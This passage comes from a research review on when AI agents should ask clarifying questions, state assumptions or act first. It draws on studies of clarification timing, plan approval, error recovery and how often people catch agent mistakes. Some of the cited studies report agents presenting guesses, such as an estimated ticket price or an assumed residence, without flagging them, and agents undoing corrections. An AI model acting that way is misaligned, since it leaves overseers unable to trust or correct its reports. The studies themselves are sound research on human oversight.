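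These arguments are about an ideal assistant, which has to keep a probability for every objective the person might have and update all of them as it goes. Shah points out that the problem can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden, and that such problems are very hard to solve computationally. Laidlaw and colleagues made the approach work in a large building game, but their assistant couldn't ask questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times, but there too the assistant sees only the person's actions.

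An office agent can get some of the benefit without solving the full problem. It can list the steps of the job, mark the ones that depend on an open question, and do the others first.

### Explore-then-commit strategies

For one simple type of problem, the *bandit problem*, mathematicians have worked out how much an agent loses by finishing its learning before it uses what it has learned. The agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company with two website layouts. The company can alternate the layouts for a while and then keep the apparent winner for the rest of the month, which is called *explore-then-commit*, or it can make a new choice for each visitor.

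Let T be the number of visitors and Δ the difference between the layouts' average rewards. The reward from each visitor varies around the average in a bell curve with a variance of 1. The company's regret is the reward it can expect to lose by not always showing the better layout. For very large T, the lowest regret that a reliable strategy can achieve is about

C × log(T) / Δ

where C depends on the kind of strategy and on whether the company knows Δ in advance.

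| | Explore, then commit | Decide for every visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Δ unknown | 4 | 2 |
| Δ known | 1 | 1/2 |

Explore-then-commit has twice the regret in both rows. When Δ is unknown, this is roughly because the company tests both layouts equally before it commits, which leaves both averages in doubt. The apparent loser could really be the better layout if each average were wrong by only Δ/2, and ruling this out takes about 4 log(T)/Δ² trials of each layout. A company that decides separately for each visitor shows the better layout most of the time, so it learns that layout's average very accurately while profiting from it. Only the other average is still in doubt. It would have to be wrong by the whole of Δ to change the order, and ruling this out takes about 2 log(T)/Δ² trials of the worse layout. Each trial of the worse layout loses Δ, which gives the 4 and the 2 in the table.

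The proof requires the company to alternate between the layouts while it explores. Without a restriction like this, a company could use the best visitor-by-visitor method, count that as exploration and never commit, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) also explains.

The advantage takes time to appear. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues with Δ = 0.2, one explore-then-commit strategy did very well until TΔ² was much larger than 10, which here means well over 250 visitors. The relative difference can also shrink when there are more options. With ten options, nine of them equally bad, a good explore-then-commit strategy has at most about a third more regret in the long run.

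The bandit problem differs too much from an agent's task to show that an agent does twice as badly by asking all its questions first as by mixing them with work. In the bandit problem, a bad choice loses a little reward and doesn't affect the next visitor. A wrong choice of quarters affects every later step of the report, and the agent can't try again with a new manager. The company also sees the result of each trial, whereas an agent may get no feedback. Finally, the company can learn only by trying the layouts, but the agent can ask, and it may learn more from one word from the manager than from many trials.

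The result applies better to a weekly report than to a one-off report. It is also a reason for the agent to keep learning after it gets an answer. If the manager says "calendar" and later mentions a financial year that starts in February, the agent should reconsider, even though it has already asked.

### Asking for approval of a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Microsoft Research that browses websites, runs code and works with files. If a request seems unclear, the agent asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message, and it starts work only when the user accepts the plan. While working, it asks for help only when its own attempts have failed, but it also seeks approval before actions it judges irreversible or potentially harmful.

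Showing the user a plan can bring out information that the agent wouldn't have thought to ask for. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an unambiguous request, "buy a charger for my Surface laptop". If the agent plans to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step.

In a test on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research problems that often require web browsing or reading files, the agent working alone with GPT-4o answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each problem, it answered 51.9%. With a simulated user who had a stronger model but no notes, it answered 42.6%. These gains don't show how much the planning stage helped, because the simulated users also helped during the task and supplied the final answer when the agent had none. The user with notes supplied the final answer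 in 18% of tasks.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. Seven edited plans, usually to add personal preferences, and three were disappointed that the agent didn't take their changes into account. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. For one participant, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and that person had to correct it while it was working.

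That case illustrates the main weakness of plans, which is that a step can hide a choice. "Look up the ticket prices" is a sensible step, but nothing in it suggests a decision about where the family lives. The manager will approve "total the sales by quarter" because "quarter" has only one meaning for her, which is also why her request was unclear. The agent should state the choice in the step, for example "Quarter 1 will be January to March, not February to April."

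The agent can do that only if it has noticed the ambiguity. A draft has an advantage over a plan here, because a table with the months printed above its columns shows which quarters the agent used, even if it never considered any others.

Plans also become harder to review as they get longer. Mozannar and colleagues suggest hierarchical plans, or marking the steps where the agent needs feedback so that the user can skip the rest. For the quarterly report, the agent could mark the step that defines the quarters but not the one that removes duplicate orders.

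### Comparisons of planning with immediate work

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared a planning agent with one that started work immediately. Twenty-four people used both in Microsoft Excel in February 2026, for tasks such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. The planning agent could read the spreadsheet but not change it. It asked questions about unclear requests, then proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The averages per task were:

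| | Plan first | Start at once |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Text generated by the model (tokens, approximate) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Planning saved 0.8 turns of refinement but added 2.5 turns of other conversation. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and 22 of the 24 people were very satisfied with them after planning, compared with 23 when work began immediately. Planning therefore took more of the person's time and less of the model's, without clearly improving the result.

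The questions seem to have drawn out more new requirements than the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 37% of their new requirements came from those answers. Only 7% came from seeing the plan, and 14 of the 24 people accepted the first plan without changing it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes, may be part of the reason. The manager might approve calendar quarters in the same way.

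Most participants nevertheless preferred planning, and many liked being able to edit the plan, though only two edited it directly. The nine people who gave the most detailed initial requests enjoyed immediate work more, and one participant liked it because "You can just change your mind on the fly." The comparison of preferences was slightly biased towards planning, because the tutorial for that mode also demonstrated its special features.

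The tasks suited acting first because they took about ten minutes and the participants, who were making something for themselves, could see the spreadsheet and have it changed at once. A similar result would be much more surprising for a week's work that nobody looks at until the end.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares clearer instructions with corrections after a failed attempt. The 2026 paper reports these success rates for agents that operate a computer:

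| | GPT-5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| Instructions clarified beforehand | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Retry after pass-or-fail feedback | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| Retry after specific feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Specific feedback after a failure worked best for both models. One explanation in the paper is that clarifying the instructions beforehand can miss ambiguities that appear only during the work. But the agents that received feedback also got a second attempt, and the simulated user who gave the specific feedback had access to the test's evaluation, whereas a real manager has to find the mistake herself. The success rates also don't measure the effort each kind of help would take.

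None of these studies compares plan approval, questions without a plan and an immediate draft on the same tasks. Kumar and colleagues combined questions with a plan, so their results can't separate their effects. A direct comparison would also need to measure whether people notice mistakes, for example by planting some. *Is That Clear?* (2026) plants a mistake in two of the three answers each participant gets from an assistant that either asks questions first or answers at once.

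### Stating an assumption

Stating an assumption in one clear sentence above the table takes less of the manager's time than asking a question, because she has to reply only if the assumption is wrong. It also makes a mistake easier to notice, which can change which strategy is better. In the earlier comparison of expected losses, asking was better if she would notice 80% of mistakes, but acting first was better at 90%.

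Without such a sentence, even a correct result can mislead, because the user cannot tell whether the agent guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that select items on websites for a user, and gives them images from the user's point of view to help them work out what an unclear request refers to. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs by four models on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent made its choice, and the agent happened to pick the right one. Only three of the 78 runs followed a reply that made clear which item the user meant.

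Stating an assumption doesn't help if the manager never reads it, or reads it only after the agent has done something it can't undo. For example, writing "I'm assuming that you want this sent to shareholders" is useless if the agent sends the email a second later. Managers are also more likely to skip ten assumptions at the top of a report than one. The agent should state only the assumptions that it has some reason to doubt and that would change the result if wrong.

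Kumar and colleagues' planning agent combines assumptions with questions. If a person leaves a question unanswered, the agent makes an assumption where necessary and shows it in the plan instead of asking again. People can then answer the questions they care about and still see how the agent handled the others.

### Many small checks

Each mixed design can take little effort to deal with once but become tiresome when the agent uses it ten times in an afternoon. Some people who tried Magentic-UI complained about this. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after requesting a change to it, and six saw no need to approve putting an item in a shopping basket. But five wanted more questions when a request was underspecified, and two preferred getting several questions at once to having them spread out.

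Suppose a manager loses five minutes of concentration to each interruption and spends another half-minute on each answer. Four questions asked at different times then take 22 minutes of her time, while four in one message take seven. If the agent waits to ask each question until it needs the answer, some may turn out to be unnecessary, but even two asked separately take 11 minutes. Waiting saves her time only if no more than one of the four questions is needed.

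*ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents with ambiguous instructions, likewise found that agents asking one question after another were inefficient. It recommends training agents to anticipate several gaps before handing control back to the user, and to match how much they ask to the task's complexity.

An agent can look for those gaps while it does the shared work. After cleaning the sales records, it may know that the quarters are still unclear, that two regions have merged since last year, and that one currency has no exchange rate for March. It can ask about all three in one message and state the assumption it will use for each if the manager doesn't reply. If she answers only the question about quarters, it can use its assumptions for the other two and list them above the table.

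## How the cost of a late correction grows over a long task

In the earlier comparison of asking with acting, r, the effort of redoing work after a correction, was fixed. In a long task, r grows as more work depends on the wrong guess, so acting first works well only if the correction arrives early (premise 6).

### Commitment

Gulati and colleagues define an agent's *commitment* to a missing fact as the share of its actions so far that depend on that fact. If C(t) is the commitment at time t, they propose a limit on what the agent can still gain by learning the fact:

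value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the quarterly report takes 30 actions. The first 12 export the records, clean them and total them by month, and the other 18 depend on which quarters the manager wants.

| Actions completed | Actions that depend on the quarters | Commitment | Most the answer can still be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 100% of its initial value |
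| 15 | 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 30 | 18 | 60% | 40% |

The formula assumes that the agent can't undo the actions it has committed. That is false if the whole report is in the agent's own files, because the agent can redo 18 actions and deliver the right report. The answer is then still worth its full initial value minus the extra work. The formula can also undervalue an answer at the start of a task. If the first action depends on the missing fact, commitment reaches 100% after that action and the formula makes the answer worthless, even though the agent would have to redo only one action. Commitment is more useful as a guide to how much the agent would have to redo than as a limit on the answer's value.

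Gulati and colleagues did not measure commitment directly, but they used the idea to make predictions. Information about the goal should lose value quickly, because almost everything an agent does follows from the goal. Information about a missing data source should lose value more gradually, because it affects only the steps that use the data. A constraint may have no visible effect until the agent breaks it, and the work may then be awkward to repair.

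### What an agent learns by starting

An agent also has a reason to wait, because if it asks before looking at anything, it may ask for something it could have found in the files. In one task, the request mentioned a customer database without saying which table held the customers. Agents listed the tables and examined the columns until they found the right one. Even when the search doesn't find the answer, it can improve the question. "There are two customer tables, and one stops in 2023. Shall I use the other?" is easier to answer than "Where is the data?"

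Ignoring the time the principal takes to reply, it is worth taking one more action before asking when

chance of finding the answer × cost of the question > chance the guess is wrong × cost of redoing the action

Suppose a question counts as much as five actions and there is a 30% chance that the agent's guess is wrong. If the next action has a 10% chance of revealing the answer, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.3, so the agent should keep looking. Once it has searched the obvious folders, the chance that the next action reveals the answer may fall to 2%. The left side is then 0.1, which is below 0.3, so the agent should ask. If the next action doesn't depend on the guess, the right side is zero and the agent loses nothing by looking.

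### LHAW

To measure the effect of missing information, researchers need tasks in which they know exactly what is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such tasks by deleting details from complete tasks in three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use outside tools such as databases and search services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real code.

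A language model picked out details in each task that seemed important and hard to guess, then removed one or two of them. In one payroll task, it deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The agent still had the attendance data, the salary rates and an output column headed "Total Earnings", so it could probably work out what to do. Because a deletion doesn't prove that anything essential is missing, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each altered task to see whether they always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably managed without the detail. They also discarded tasks that the deletion had turned into a different but complete request, such as "Find all users" when the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

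This left 285 tasks. The researchers then let agents question a simulated user who knew the original instructions. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models.

| | Complete instructions | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

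On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask for clarification restored a little over half of the lost performance. The recovery seems to have been smaller on the other two tests, though the comparison is less exact there because several altered tasks share one original.

The kind of missing detail mattered too. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the affected MCP-Atlas tasks when context was missing, whether or not it could ask. When the data source or other input was missing, it solved 41% if it couldn't ask and 84% if it could. Being able to ask raised the score from 42% to 73% when the goal was missing, and from 37% to 78% when a constraint was missing.

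Recovery was incomplete partly because the agents asked poor questions. A language model that judged the exchanges found faults in the questions' quality in 45–97% of the attempts that included questions, depending on the agent's model. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. The rarest fault it found was bad timing, in only 0–4% of these attempts, although Gulati and colleagues cite LHAW as evidence that agents ask at the wrong moment. But LHAW could not show how much timing matters, because the agents chose when to ask.

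### Supplying the missing fact at a fixed time

Gulati and colleagues removed that choice in 84 of the LHAW tasks by disabling the tool for asking questions and having the user volunteer the missing detail partway through, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that the same model usually needed with complete instructions. For comparison, they also ran every task with complete instructions, and again without ever supplying the detail.

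Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) worked on all three tests, and DeepSeek V3.2 joined them on MCP-Atlas. With three attempts under each condition, this came to 6,048 runs. The scores again count a task as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. These are the results for MCP-Atlas:

| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
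|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agents scored 0.80 when they had the goal from the start and 0.40 without it. Those that learned it 10% of the way through the task kept almost all of that 0.40 benefit. Those that learned it at 30% kept a quarter of the benefit, and by 70% it was gone.

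One task asked for data in a format that would suit a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but without clarification the models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When they were told about CSV 10% of the way through the task, they used it from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Converting JSON to CSV usually takes one step, so the late correction may have failed only because the models didn't go back to finished work.

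Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the input keeps its value until about halfway through a task, much longer than information about the goal. Their table supports this only weakly. Learning the input at the start raised the score by 0.24, while learning it at 30% or 50% raised it by only 0.03, an eighth as much. With 28 combinations of task and model in that row, 0.03 is about one extra success. Proportionally, the input lost its value at least as fast as the goal. In absolute terms, waiting from 10% to 30% lowered the score more when the goal was missing (0.28) than when the input was (0.10).

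The constraint row gives no information about timing because agents did no better with complete instructions than when the constraint was missing. The context row is based on only five combinations.

### Late information about code

The results for SWE-Bench Pro look quite different:

| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
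| Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task still scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for an agent that never learned it. That improvement was about two-thirds of the benefit of having the goal from the start.

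This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which states that any clarification after the midpoint makes performance worse than never asking. Across the three tests, there are 22 scores for information supplied at 70% or 90%. Twelve are higher than the score without the information, four are equal and six are lower. Only two of the six are lower by more than 0.05, and one of those comes from the row with five combinations. The body of the paper is more cautious and reports no sharp point after which clarification becomes useless. Its significance tests found a reliable benefit only for information supplied at 30% or earlier, and only for goals and constraints without which agents consistently failed, but failing to detect a later benefit in such a small sample does not show that late clarification does harm.

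A plausible reason for the difference is that code can be edited, and the tests run only on the final version. An agent that learns late that it changed the wrong function can restore that function and change another. It can also reuse what it has learned about the rest of the program. Some code tasks were also much longer, at up to 121 actions compared with 20 on MCP-Atlas, which leaves more actions for repairs after a message at 90%.

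The experiment can't confirm this explanation, for several reasons.

- Some code tasks usually took one action. All five messages then arrived at action 1, so the "90%" message wasn't late at all. Because of how the researchers rounded, the same would happen in any task that usually took two actions. The paper doesn't report how many tasks were this short.
- Each row has between 12 and 31 combinations of task and model. The rows add up to 88, although 18 tasks and three models give only 54, so some runs seem to count in more than one row.
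- Several scores are higher than the score with complete instructions. This may be chance, or a separate message may draw more attention to a detail than the original request did. In the latter case, part of the benefit at 90% comes from emphasis.

On TheAgentCompany, timing made little visible difference. Even with complete instructions, agents succeeded only 20% of the time for goals, 29% for inputs and 0% for constraints.

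Agents also wasted more work when information arrived later. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before receiving the message with the missing information and it did not appear in a run with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share rose from zero when the message arrived at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%, and on SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions to 10.4. These figures probably overstate the waste because they include searches that gave the agent useful information. Still, an agent that is corrected late can waste a lot of effort even when its final result is good.

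### When the models asked

Gulati and colleagues let the models decide when to ask questions in their 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked its first at 50%.

The models were warned that the task might lack critical information and told to use the question tool for any missing details. That makes Gemini's failure to ask more striking, and the other models might have asked even less without these instructions. Instructions can have a large effect on how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, but only 124 when they told it that the user was very busy.

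On average, GPT-5.2 asked within the paper's best window for inputs, which covers up to 50% of the run, although the abstract states that no model asked within the best window. The windows come mainly from MCP-Atlas, but the models' questions were observed on TheAgentCompany, where knowing the goal earlier made no clear difference. The models tended to ask in the middle of a task, but the sessions don't show how much this harmed the results. GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

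### Interruptions during web tasks

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, also supplied information at fixed times, using 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map. Each task began with a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message put it right. They tested the effect of timing by sending the message at different points in the run. Two of the models had these success rates:

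| | No message | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Opus did best when the message came latest, and Sonnet lost only a few points. One reason may be that the researchers designed the messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress. In such tasks, most of the early work is useful whatever the message contains.

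Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models handle late messages worse. Part of the evidence is doubtful. The published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 40, 60 and 80% are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1 on every website, probably because of a copying error.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither timing experiment seems to have a published repeat with the newer models. A stronger model may repair its work better, as Opus did here. But people also give stronger models longer tasks, so a late correction can affect much more work.

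### Holding on to the first guess

An agent may fail to change its work even when the change is easy. In one of the map tasks, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user added that the trip should start at Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route, though it only needed to edit one field.

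*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they performed 39% worse on average when they received instructions piece by piece than when they received the same instructions all at once. The models often attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) replies that an early tentative answer isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users in the experiment did not correct the models' wrong assumptions. A real person would often object to a wrong draft. The drop is therefore better evidence against acting on a guess without feedback than against acting first and accepting corrections.

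One remedy is to return to a version of the work from before the mistake. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GitHarness*, built a system that saves the agent's work after each turn together with the requirements in force at the time. When the user changes something, the system picks the saved version that best fits the new requirements and continues from there. They tested it in seven-turn tasks in which a simulated user added, changed or withdrew requirements. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one of three agent systems, they got these success rates:

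| | Carry on from the latest state | Start again | Return to a suitable version | Reduction in text processed, compared with carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 67% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Web research questions | 37% | 45% | 58% | 55% |
| Database queries | 71% | 72% | 78% | 36% |

Starting again was at least as good as carrying on in all three rows, which suggests that keeping all the old work did about as much harm as good. Returning to a suitable saved version was better than either, and its advantage over carrying on grew in longer sessions. On research reports, the scores of agents that carried on fell from 42.9 points in 10-turn sessions to 34.5 in 30-turn sessions, while those of agents using saved versions fell only from 49.5 to 47.3.

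If the manager objected to the quarters after action 30, the agent could likewise return to the version saved after action 12 and redo only the 18 later actions.

### The cost of late fixes in software

Software engineers have argued for decades about how quickly the cost of a mistake grows. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, 2001) gives a well-known estimate that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as during the requirements and design phase. For small, non-critical systems, it puts the ratio closer to 5 to 1. The usual explanation is that later work builds on the mistake, so one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and documentation. McConnell (2001) gave a similar rule of thumb, that late removal costs 10 to 100 times as much, but noted that people had begun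 to dispute it.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. The book relied on data from large systems of the 1970s, and later researchers could not get the original figures. Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The table gives the median time in minutes to resolve a mistake, by the stage when it arose and the stage when developers removed it.

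| Mistake arose in | Review at the same stage | Tests of single parts | Tests of combined parts | Tests of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The time needed to resolve a mistake never increased by close to a hundredfold. The only statistically reliable increase was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a review of the requirements and 24 minutes in tests of individual parts.

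The two sides were partly measuring different things. Boehm and Basili's ratio compares fixes after delivery with fixes at the start, whereas Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery. Their result contradicts the older reports of 40-fold to 100-fold increases *before* delivery. But they calculated the time per mistake by dividing all the time spent in a round of reviews or tests by the number of mistakes it removed. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation, and the study didn't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. A few wrong assumptions could have taken weeks to repair without changing the median much. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, though, the largest increase was threefold, from at least 42 minutes to at least 126 for mistakes in requirements.

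The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, which includes frequent reviews. Developers removed 44% of the mistakes before anyone wrote code, so few wrong assumptions could spread. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and methods may have made late changes easier, and that corrections may still get harder with delay in very large systems.

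For an agent, it may matter most whether a mistake is found before or after delivery. Before delivering the report, the agent can redo 18 actions in a few minutes, but restoring a saved version of the file won't help once the manager has presented the figures to the board.

### What to settle early

The evidence for asking early is clearest when the goal is missing. On MCP-Atlas, a short delay did the most damage in that case, so an agent that doesn't know what it should produce ought to find out before it makes anything that depends on the answer.

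An agent can look for a missing input before asking about it. It should ask once it has searched the likely places, and it shouldn't assume that waiting until the halfway point is safe.

The cost of learning a constraint late varies more. An agent that learns at the end that the manager wants figures in thousands can divide them by a thousand, but a spending limit is useless after the agent has bought something. Even a simple late repair can go wrong. In one office task, agents told halfway through to give figures in thousands sometimes introduced rounding or formatting errors, and scored lower than agents that were never told. There is too little data on timing to support a rule for missing context, though agents in LHAW often managed without that context.

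These categories are only a rough guide. LHAW classes time periods as constraints, so the choice between fiscal and calendar quarters is a constraint, even though it changes every total in the report. An agent can decide better by checking which of its next actions depend on the reading. For the quarterly report, it needs an answer by action 12. It could instead guess and show the manager a rough table at action 13, and it would have to redo only that action if the guess was wrong. But if she doesn't look at the table until action 30, the agent will have 17 more actions to redo.

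## Agent autonomy and whether mistakes are noticed

An agent that acts on a guess relies on its principal to notice if the guess is wrong (premise 5). In the earlier comparison of asking with acting first, changing only the chance that the manager notices a mistake moved the agent's threshold for acting from 50% to 90% confidence. That chance depends partly on how closely she follows the agent's work.

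### The steps of a correction

A correction succeeds only if five things happen in turn:

1. The person looks at the result.
2. She understands what the agent assumed.
3. She sees that the assumption is wrong.
4. She says so.
5. The agent repairs everything that depended on the assumption.

Suppose the manager wanted a report on fiscal quarters, but the agent sends her a finished one on calendar quarters, with columns headed "Q1" to "Q4". She may forward it unread. If she opens it, she may check that the regions add up to the quarterly totals and that no month is missing. Both checks pass, because the agent's arithmetic is correct. She reads "Q1" as February to April, so she can't tell from the heading that the agent used January to March. If she remembers a higher figure for the first quarter, she may assume that returned goods explain the difference.

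If she does notice the mistake, she may say nothing because she has a board meeting in ten minutes. If she writes "Q1 should start in February", the agent may rebuild the table but leave the old growth rates in the summary.

If each step has a 90% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole correction succeeds only 59% of the time. In the earlier example, acting first was better than asking only if the whole correction succeeded more than about 83% of the time.

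### How often people find the mistake

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed these steps one by one. They had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. The researchers traced what happened in 71 such cases:

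| Step reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. The largest drop is between checking at all and checking something relevant. In one task, for example, the code for a running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a manager who only adds up the regions would not find the mistake. To find it, she would have to compare the first column with the sales from February to April.

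People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. *CoworkerBench* (2026) found a similar gap when people did simulated days of office work, many of them with an AI assistant. The scores people gave themselves were unrelated to their actual scores and were 27 points too high on average. An agent therefore learns little from a reply like "looks good" unless it knows what the person checked.

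A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Detection rates vary too much to use a single figure when comparing asking with acting. The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Subject knowledge does not guarantee a high rate either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

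Another important difference is that the programmers in these experiments could compare the code with written requirements, whereas the manager compares a report with what she had in mind. That could help her, since she is the authority on what she wants, but she has no list to check the report against.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the kind of assumptions she would have to spot. People used Magentic-UI for the Seattle Aquarium task described earlier. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed the estimate. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington state.

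The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work. Twelve people used a summary to judge finished answers, some of which were wrong. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a text that cited its evidence, and 65% when it was a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

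In a third study, also with 12 people, a new display built around requirements and assumptions helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display. A study this small could easily fail to detect a moderate improvement, but the result still weakens the case for relying on a stated assumption. A manager who reads "I've used calendar quarters" and knows why it matters can easily check it, but someone skimming a list of six assumptions may be reassured just by seeing the list.

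### Objecting, and getting a repair

Some people notice a problem and don't report it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. The second decision may have been sensible, because not every flaw is worth reporting. But the agent receives no message in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

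An objection also has to lead to a repair. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. The models received no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or guidance on how to repair it. These are the results for customer-service tasks, with all the models combined:

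| Help | Runs in which the agent corrected the error (out of 455) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Told that something was wrong | 11 |
| Told which action was wrong | 14 |
| Given repair guidance | 54 |

The agent also finished the customer's task and met the other requirements, such as telling the customer about the error, in only 17 of those 54 runs. The rates are low partly because some errors had no possible fix and most of the models were fairly weak. With repair guidance, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 13 of the 18 customer-service cases that had a known fix. In another set of tasks, agents with such guidance corrected an error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

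A manager who writes "this isn't right" may therefore get a much smaller correction than she expects. She is more likely to get what she wants if she writes "The first quarter runs from February to April, so change the table, the chart and the growth rates", but she can do that only if she knows what else depended on the quarters. The agent is better placed to keep a list of those dependencies.

### Three levels of autonomy

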